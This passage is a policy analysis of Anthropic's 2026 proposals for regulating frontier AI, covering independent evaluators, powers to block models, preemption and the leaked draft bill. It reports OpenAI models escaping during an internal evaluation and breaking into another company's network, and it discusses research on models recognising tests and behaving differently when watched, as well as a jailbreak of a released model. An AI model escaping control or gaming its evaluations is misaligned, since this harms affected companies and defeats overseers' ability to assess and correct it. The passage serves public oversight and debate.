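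A covered developer would have to:

- publish and follow a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify every year that the company has complied;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones that it uses internally;
- publish a system card when it releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones, or that has materially weaker safeguards;
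- report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days of discovering them;
- engage at least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment;
- protect its models against outside attackers and its own staff, hire people to try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a member of the public should be able to follow most of the reasoning in a risk report and reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen all of the developer's information. SB 53 requires only summaries. The proposal would still let developers remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they would have to say what kind of information they had removed.

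The penalties would also be stronger, rising with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. Anthropic suggests no rate, but even 0.1% of its own annual revenue would be about $65 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The proposal would protect contractors as well as employees who report a danger.

The proposal's definition of an incident is better than California's in one respect, because the theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, but it is just as narrow on loss of control. OpenAI's models broke into another company's network without injuring anyone, so unless they had also deceived OpenAI, the company might not have had to report the break-in. Amodei's essay, published alongside the proposal, goes further and calls for prompt reporting of safety incidents in all four areas.

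### The evaluators

Anthropic's proposed evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report and system cards unredacted and have access to the most capable models. The developer would have to give reasonable answers to the evaluator's questions. The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, covering how well the developer had argued, whether it had redacted too much, and whether the evaluator disagreed with its estimate of any of the four risks. Apart from confidential information, the evaluator could publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

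The right to publish is probably the best protection in the proposal. Evaluators have usually worked under private contracts and depended on developers' goodwill for access, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. An evaluator with a legal right to publish has less to fear from displeasing a developer, though it could still lose the next contract.

Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Its proposal would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and to certify their independence. It also suggests that an agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign the best to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Other possibilities include licences, a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take jobs with developers, and a common fund to pay the fees.

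Most of these measures are described as things governments "could" do. Unless legislators adopt them, a developer would choose its own evaluator and presumably pay it. Under ARI's firmer proposal, government examiners would do all the work at first, and private evaluators would join them only after an official had certified that there were enough good ones. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and evaluators would have to rotate.

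### How a government could block a model

Amodei's essay is definite that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. The Advanced AI Framework is more tentative. Anthropic writes that there is "much room for debate" about the method, offers a set of options, and says that legislators could begin with something lighter. In the main option, an agency could act against a developer in four situations:

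1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

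The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of models already on the market.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to seek a remedy in court instead of imposing one itself, with a fast procedure or temporary measures for imminent dangers. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. Most importantly, it could act only on one of the four violations, not on its own opinion that a model was dangerous.

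The proposal requires regular outside evaluation but does not require the evaluator to finish before a model is released. Suppose Alder releases a model in March and judges the risk of cyberattacks acceptable in its system card. In July its evaluator publishes a review reporting a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency can then ask a court to ban Alder's next model and, if the danger is severe enough, to limit the current one, which the public has already had for four months.

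OpenAI had made nearly the opposite choice in a blueprint published eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on the blueprint, explains that OpenAI wanted a compulsory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed a veto but no fixed test before release. A legislator who took Amodei's essay literally would need both the test and the veto.

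Suppose Alder's evaluator had called the risk moderate, and the agency's own scientists thought this badly wrong. Under the limit on its discretion, the agency would have to prove that the evaluator was unqualified, biased, or short of time or access. It would have no grounds to challenge an honest mistake by a competent evaluator. This gives a great deal of power to a private organisation that may be paid by the company it evaluates, so limiting the agency's discretion makes sense only with strict rules on evaluators' independence. Anthropic presents both measures as options, and a legislature could easily adopt the limit without the independence rules.

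There is good reason to limit the agency, because a government that could block any model at will could punish companies it disliked and reward those that did it favours. ARI addresses this problem differently, with an emergency order that takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This lets officials act on a danger that an evaluator has missed, but requires them to justify the order to a judge within days. It seems the better design for a fast-moving danger, although a 72-hour order is no help against a model whose weights are already public.

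### Aircraft and AI models

Amodei models the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States. The comparison is easy to understand and politically attractive, because almost nobody thinks airlines would be better without safety rules.

An aircraft certifier knows fairly precisely what to look for. Engineers bend a wing to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. Regulators generally want a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur only about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate this from how often parts fail. These standards draw on a century of flight and thousands of crash investigations. The design stays much the same for years, and a manufacturer needs approval for important changes.

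Frontier models have hardly any of this. Nobody can say how often a model will help someone make a weapon, or what rate would be acceptable. Developers constantly change models, filters and tools, so a test result from March may not apply to the product in April. Unlike an aircraft wing, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

Anthropic's proposal doesn't supply the missing standards either. It would have each developer write its own safety framework, and it doesn't define "significant risk". ARI would have the government set minimum standards and raise them over time, which is much closer to what the FAA does. But a standard needs a measurement, and some of the dangers don't have one yet.

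Amodei could reply that aviation did not start with good standards. Congress began federal certification of aircraft in 1926, when engineers understood far less about why planes crashed, and the standards improved because regulators had the job of improving them. That is a fair defence of creating an agency now. It is a weaker reason to expect the agency to keep people safe, because aviation regulators learned from accidents that killed at most a few hundred people each, and an engineered plague could kill far more.

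The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing employees misled the agency about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A new AI regulator would have less experience than the FAA and should expect similar trouble.

In the same essay, Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline and asks agencies to be less sceptical. He distinguishes the two cases by arguing that AI will make drugs safer and more predictable, while AI itself brings unfamiliar dangers. The distinction is reasonable, but his complaint also shows he knows that an approval agency can become too slow and too sceptical.

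### What outside testing can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how far outsiders can check a developer. It sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence each one justifies. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and its dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon.

| Level of assurance | Time and access | What it can find | What it would miss | Cost | Feasible |
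|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly questioning the model from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| Moderate | Months, with some access to the model's internals, records and staff | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | 2026 |
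| High | Several years, with full access | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, unknown weaknesses in alignment methods | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

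By the end of 2025, AI evaluators had reached at best "limited" assurance, which is weaker than the "reasonable" assurance used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Brundage and colleagues wanted the leading developers to move to the moderate level soon. If an audit of that kind cost $1 million, a company just above Anthropic's revenue threshold would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, so expense is a weak reason not to do one.

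Anthropic's proposal would guarantee less than that. The evaluator would get documents, models and answers, but no explicit right to inspect training logs, interview staff or reproduce the company's tests. The arrangement resembles the evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the limited level. As with SB 53, Anthropic was asking for a law that would require something it had already tried.

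Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of a model can still give a misleading picture of the company. An evaluator might examine a well-protected public product and never see a riskier version that the developer's own engineers use, or test a model with one set of filters just before the company changes them. The proposal requires risk reports to cover internal versions, but a review every six months will miss many filter changes.

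Testing for misuse is more reliable at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a network, the model can do it, whatever the evaluator's methods, but if the evaluator fails, somebody more skilled might still succeed. In the British institute's tests, for example, Mythos Preview's results were still improving as the institute gave it more computing power.

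Misalignment is harder to test for, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic had seen this in its own experiments, and other researchers have since studied it more widely. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained simple detectors to read the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Their results suggested that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests as tests. Asking a model whether it is being tested is a flawed approach, because the question itself reveals the test.

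*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 openly available models. It concludes that recognising a test involves several capabilities, so a good score can mislead unless the tester says which of them the study measured. In September 2026, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues wrote in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often tell when somebody is evaluating them. They published a tool that measures how well each model spots tests and how easy each test is to spot. An agency could use the tool to reject the most obvious tests. That would help for a while, although a more capable model may recognise the remaining tests too.

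Detectors like those used on Llama need access to a model's internals. A legislature that wanted evaluators to look for misalignment would therefore have to give them that access explicitly, because Anthropic's proposal provides only for access to "the developer's most capable models". Even with access to the internals, an evaluator who found no sign of misalignment using the methods available at the time could not conclude that the model was safe.

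### The gap on loss of control

The second half of the Advanced AI Framework is about preparing society for attacks. For biological attacks, Anthropic wants governments to screen orders for synthetic genes, watch for unfamiliar pathogens and stockpile reusable respirators. For cyberattacks, it wants agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now, each in under seven days, and to keep a reserve of equipment that power and water companies would struggle to replace.

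The proposal covers loss of control and automated research in a single paragraph. Anthropic calls this part of the agenda less mature and names two promising directions: ways to detect and respond to AI systems acting outside their developers' control, and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. It does not say who would build these, who would order a shutdown, or how anyone would shut down a system that had copied itself to other people's computers.

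The admission matters for the first half of the proposal because the agency can block a model for loss of control only when a developer or an evaluator finds a significant risk of it. Khan, writing about OpenAI's blueprint, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's proposal has the same problem. In practice, the power to block would be useful against models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the agency could rarely use it against loss of control, the danger that worries Amodei's most pessimistic critics.

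ARI is more specific about automated research. Developers would file confidential figures every three months, including how much of their computing power goes to AI systems working alone and what share of the results a human checks. They would report any major change within four business days. These reports would give officials a better chance of seeing a runaway loop begin than a report every six months would, though they would not stop it.

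### The terms for preemption

Anthropic asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The company's conditions were:

- The federal law must equal or exceed the strongest measures in the proposal.
- It may displace state law only on the functions that Congress has expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators.
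- Courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.
- Obeying the federal law must not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

These terms protect the states much more than OpenAI's, which would turn the common parts of the state laws into a federal law and then preempt the states. Khan's main worry about that plan is that Congress can preempt state law in a day, but a federal agency may need years to develop tests and hire people, and nobody would be in charge in the meantime.

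Anthropic's conditions reduce that danger without removing it. They require Congress to enact a strong regime but don't specify whether the agency must be ready before federal law preempts state law. It's also hard to say what "the strongest measures" are, because the proposal presents its enforcement powers as a list of options. A company that wanted early preemption could argue that fines and lawsuits were enough, while a state could argue that the agency needed the power to block models. States could also lose the right to be stricter within the functions that Congress took over, which ARI would let them keep.

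### The reception

The White House had just chosen a voluntary system. Its executive order in early June directed agencies to develop classified tests for frontier models and to work with willing companies on a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described the order as going further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step.

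In Congress, the idea of published rules drew more support than any particular plan. The letter from Senator Schiff's office called the administration's handling of AI models "ad hoc and unpredictable", citing among other things an order issued to Anthropic two days after the company released its proposal. In a statement the same month, Senator Warner's office (2026) quoted senators who wanted a "clear public framework" and named both misuse and misalignment as reasons. Both documents fit Anthropic's argument that the government should act by known rules, but neither amounts to support for its plan. Over the summer, bipartisan legislation raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

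Sacks predicted "long queues" of models waiting for approval. That is a fair objection to the comparison with the FAA, and to OpenAI's plan if the government's evaluators were short of staff. It mostly doesn't apply to the text of Anthropic's proposal, under which a developer in good standing need not wait for anyone. Sacks also said China would not accept the same constraints. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content, but this is a weak reply because those rules have little to do with catastrophic risk. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai read the essay as partly a message to investors about Anthropic's head start in complying with regulation.

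Campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction were disappointed for other reasons. Alex Amadori works at ControlAI, which wants international limits on the development of superhuman AI. He wrote in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that the plan "does not address catastrophic risks". He also quoted Nate Soares, who accused Amodei of "softpedaling" by mentioning loss of control only in a single throwaway line. A reader objected that Amodei had called for audits and a power to block releases.

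Soares has a point about the essay, which gives far more space to drugs, jobs and China than to loss of control, although loss of control is one of the four risks that developers would have to test for. Amadori makes the more serious objection, that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI and not just its deployment. The proposal would give them no power to stop a training run. The July incident supports him, because OpenAI's models got out during an internal evaluation and a ban on releasing them would not have protected Hugging Face.

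## 2026: government action against Anthropic and its leaked draft bill

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models. On 12 June, without such a law, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Both disputes probably shaped the draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress later that year, which would have made it hard for the government to block any model.

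### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems.

The government relied on two different laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on each. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's main argument, that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security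 risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a point, since an army can't depend on software that its supplier might alter during a dispute. But Anthropic's safety proposals rely on developers keeping that control so they can repair a model, add filters or withdraw it. A developer may now lose government business for keeping the control it needs to correct a dangerous model.

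### The order of 12 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, the order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one because it cited no statute that would allow a permit system.

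The Commerce Department used export control law to act more quickly. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations and Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, to the public. Then somebody found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, writes that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted the government, which put both models under export controls. The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because an online service cannot reliably check its users' nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

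Anthropic had spent more than a year urging the Commerce Department to enforce chip export controls more aggressively when the department used the same kind of power against the company. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules under which courts review federal agencies, so Anthropic had little prospect of a quick hearing.

The next company affected was OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organisations. It said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

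Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. A voluntary system becomes compulsory when companies believe that refusing will hurt them more than agreeing. The executive order did not require OpenAI to get permission, but OpenAI limited its release at the government's request, two weeks after the government had shown that it could take a rival's models off the market.

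People with different politics had already reached this conclusion. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) cites the treatment of GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

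The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still refusing to release information in early November. In a normal licensing system, the conditions are public and refused applicants can appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the model's release.

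These events supported Anthropic's argument for published rules. They also gave the company a strong reason to fear any official who could block a model at will.

### What the draft would do

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed the same day that the draft was its own, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson told AFP that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", as The Standard reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

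Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the main terms:

- The government could block the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
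- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department and check developers' models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.
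- The federal law would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights alone.

Anthropic's draft uses the same harm figures as California's SB 53, but to determine which models the government can stop rather than which risks a developer must assess and write about. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, whereas SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material" risk.

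The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle to blocking a model than the figures. If a model created a 1% chance that someone would start an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, 200 times the threshold of 50. A judge could still refuse to block the model because nobody had begun to plan an attack, so the danger was not imminent.

### A dangerous model under the draft

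Alder, the invented laboratory with a large budget and few customers, plans to release a new model on a Friday. On Monday its evaluator finds that the model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, despite its filters.

Alder chose this evaluator and pays it. The evaluator certified its own qualifications, because the draft sets no standards for them. It must now decide whether the risk is imminent. If it calls the risk serious but not imminent, it doesn't have to warn the government within 72 hours and is more likely to keep Alder as a client.

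If it is honest and warns the Commerce Department on Thursday, the department still cannot order Alder to wait. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that government lawyers must present their own detailed case to a judge, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm an order would do to Alder, its users and the public.

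Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is clear, so the government might still win before Friday. But Alder's scientists know the model better than anyone in the courtroom, and they can argue that no student is known to have tried this. If the judge wants a week to read the evidence, Alder can publish the weights on Friday as scheduled, and an order the following week would then achieve almost nothing.

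### The draft and its rivals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. The bill grew out of their Great American AI Act, a draft that House Democrats had rejected in June. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped persuade Trahan. Critics would later compare Anthropic's own draft with the FRONTIER Act.

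The FRONTIER Act puts heavier duties on larger developers. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually check the largest ones, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the same figures for such a risk as Anthropic's draft, 50 people or $1 billion.

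| | Advanced AI Framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm; missing reports; an unqualified, biased or obstructed evaluator | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at its request | The Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
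| What the government can stop | Future releases and, in extreme cases, use of existing models | Development and deployment | Release or use |
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; licences and random assignment as options | Licensed | Registered, but they certify themselves |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the Framework | Overridden on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Overridden in much the same areas; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
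| Security, escaped models and automated research | Security duties; automated research is one of four named risks | Weaker than Anthropic's draft, in Hashim's view | Better provisions than the FRONTIER Act, in Hashim's view |

In Alder's case, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the release immediately on Thursday and leave any dispute until afterwards. It would also cover development, so officials could act while a dangerous model was still inside the laboratory. Critics had complained that Anthropic's June proposal gave the government no such power.

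Anthropic's draft does better on some of the newest dangers. Hashim, who edits Transformer, says it has good rules on companies' security and ways of handling escaped models and the risks of automated AI research. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test in July, so these provisions address a real weakness, but they would still depend on evaluators who certify themselves.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's own Framework. In June the company had offered several ways to limit the agency's power and several ways to keep evaluators independent. The draft adopted one of the stricter limits, a court order for every block, and left out licences, ratings and random assignment for evaluators. Under the Framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk gave the agency grounds to act, but the draft required the department to prove the danger again from the beginning.

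Congress was meanwhile considering stronger measures. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also override state AI laws. Anthropic had been the first large developer to propose blocking dangerous models, but its draft bill four months later included a weaker version of that power than the leading House bill.

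### The objections

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, expected that without licences or standards, evaluators would compete to sell the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Credit rating agencies faced similar competition before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to thousands of mortgage investments that later collapsed. The fee did not formally depend on the grade, but a bank could take its next deal to a friendlier agency. The draft's ban on payment by result would not stop developers from switching to friendlier evaluators in the same way.

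Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge must consider the harm of blocking a model, but the draft mentions no duty to consider the harm of leaving it available. The judge would already have had to find a risk to more than 50 people, so the omission is less extreme than it sounds. But it would give a developer's lawyers another argument after the government had proved its case.

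Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model, because one clause stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. No state has yet used such a power, and California's SB 53 allows only fines. But a state's attorney general can already ask a court to halt a serious danger to the public, and a legislature could create a more specific power next year. The draft would replace both options with a federal procedure that is difficult to use.

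The draft would also have overridden laws that Anthropic was promoting. It covered state laws on third-party evaluation, so Congress could have cancelled the evaluations required by the Massachusetts bill soon after Anthropic helped to win them.

Hashim's most serious complaint was that nobody could improve the system without a new act of Congress. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states could not do so instead. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, argued that Congress should override state safety laws only if the federal regime "can evolve in time". Hashim noted that Jack Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might come in 2027. If Clark is right, the rules could be out of date within a year of passing. Anthropic had recognised this problem in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 but wanted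 regulators to be able to update the rules.

Hashim and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself from the government. Their explanation fits the draft's timing and content. The company had reason to fear the government, since a federal court had just found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and an official with an emergency power could do so again. But a law can protect developers from abuse by giving them a fast hearing after an emergency order. Anthropic's draft instead required officials to win a hearing before they could stop anything.

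### Cimino's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He said the draft put the Framework into legislative language and that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices at their request. He said it left out some ideas, such as Amodei's proposals on the pace of AI development, because they were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length and disputes it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

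Cimino conceded most on preemption. He called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down its models. He also gave a political reason for including preemption, which was that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that limits no one's power to regulate. That was a practical concern in October but became less pressing after the Democrats won control of Congress in November.

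He defended the principle by pointing to nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where federal law also overrides state rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a reactor before anyone can run it, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, before a company can sell it. States give way in both fields because of these checks. The comparisons work against the draft because it would take power from the states without giving any federal agency a comparable check.

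Cimino wrote that the power to block models needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government never used it. He compared the court order to how the law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, where a court can sensibly weigh costs against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

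Even on its own terms, Cimino's comparison supports a stronger bill. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger at work. The court can issue an order without first notifying the employer, but such an order lasts at most five days. A threat to one worker's life is enough under the Act, while the draft requires a threat to more than 50 people. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, an endangered worker can sue to make the government act. Critics found no similar pressure in the draft on officials who do nothing.

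Cimino added that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. This weakens the claim that nobody could stop a dangerous model quickly, because officials could repeat what they did on 12 June. It also makes the draft much less useful to Anthropic as protection. A government that can issue an export order overnight will often do that rather than prove its case to a judge, so the secretive procedure that Anthropic had good reason to dislike would remain in use alongside the new, careful one.

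Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the harm figures directly from California law, though he agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz accepted that the figures had always been a compromise between worried people, who want them lower, and industry, which wants them higher. He thought the break-in at Hugging Face had changed the balance of power between the two sides. The known damage there was far below $1 billion, so the figures are too high to let the government act on the warning signs it is most likely to get.

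Mowshowitz was also unimpressed by the argument that the draft was only a partial first step. He wrote that everyone in Washington understands a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants, and that later negotiations start from there. If the company known for asking for strict rules starts by asking for little, legislators have little reason to ask for more.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei responded in early December to an advocate of strong AI safeguards, who had written that Anthropic's lobbying did not match its public positions. The full translation on 凤凰网 does not name the advocate. Amodei wrote that some congressional offices had asked for the Framework in legal form, and that he told his team to go ahead to show that Anthropic was serious about it. He regarded the text as one of many parts that many authors would combine over a long process, and not even as a first draft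 of a complete law.

He admitted that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a finished bill and that the preemption language was too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. He had not read the draft himself. He wrote that if it had been a serious attempt to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with members of Congress, as he had with SB 1047.

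This makes deliberate deception less likely, because a company secretly trying to weaken regulation would probably word its draft more carefully. But it still reflects badly on Anthropic, which gave Congress proposed legal text on the subject it describes as most urgent without its chief executive checking that the text matched his own proposal. The congressional staff who received it had no reason to think Anthropic meant it less seriously than any other draft.

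Amodei also insisted that Anthropic has always advocated exactly what it publishes, but the draft's treatment of state laws shows that this is wrong. In June, he and the company had called for "surgical" preemption, subject to four conditions. By Cimino's account, the draft met two of them, because it resolved ambiguities in favour of the states and preserved state common law on liability. It did not meet the condition that the federal law be as strong as the Framework's strongest measures. Amodei's own admission about the wording suggests that it also failed the requirement to override only what was necessary. The evidence fits haste at least as well as a change of policy.

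He was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislation again. It might instead offer members of Congress a looser framework to use in their own bills, and judge state and federal bills against five measures he had set out shortly before. This would avoid another embarrassing leak, but it would also make Anthropic's lobbying harder to check, because critics found the October draft's weaknesses by reading its exact words.

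### Would a court make the regulator stricter?

Amodei kept the idea of requiring a court order. He thought a regulator answerable to a court would be stricter than an agency with unlimited power to block models, which would never have to develop a disciplined process and so might approve too much.

Aviation partly supports his argument. Almost nobody challenges the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an aircraft in court, and the agency missed the fatal flaw in the 737 MAX. The order of 12 June also fits the first half of his argument. Officials acted under a law that largely prevents judicial review, gave the public no clear standard, and reversed themselves after 19 days. They were undisciplined, but it would be odd to call them lenient, since they had forced the withdrawal of two models already in use.

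The history of chemical regulation, one of Cimino's own comparisons, is much less favourable. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos after ten years of work. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, mainly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome solution. Having to satisfy a sceptical court had made the agency careful, but it had also convinced the agency that trying to ban a chemical was not worth ten years of work. It made almost no use of its power to ban existing chemicals until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

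Drug regulation supports the same conclusion. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve a new drug, and courts usually defer to its scientists. By Amodei's theory this should make the agency lax, yet in June he complained that drug approval was too slow and too sceptical. The agency is strict mainly because a company has to prove a drug safe and effective before selling it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to prove a model dangerous, and the company can sell it in the meantime. Who has to prove the case, and whether the product can be sold in the meantime, probably matter more than whether a judge is involved.

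The draft also falls short of the discipline Amodei wants, because officials must give a judge their reasons only when they try to block a model, not when they let a dangerous one through. Overworked officials would soon notice that doing nothing is easier and carries no risk of losing in court. For his argument to hold, the law would also have to make officials justify their approvals and their inaction, for instance by letting outsiders sue when the department ignores an evaluator's warning.

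The 72-hour emergency orders proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep most of the strengths of his argument without requiring the government to win in court first. Officials would still have to defend their reasons to a judge to get more time, but Alder's model would be offline while they did.

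## September to December 2026: the call to slow AI development

Anthropic's leaked draft bill left out Amodei's newest proposal, that frontier developers should slow down. He had published it on Saturday 12 September 2026, five weeks before the leak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's abilities were growing too fast for safety work to keep up. Under his remedy, which he called "pacing", developers would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call by the following Monday.

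### Faster research and a swarm of agents

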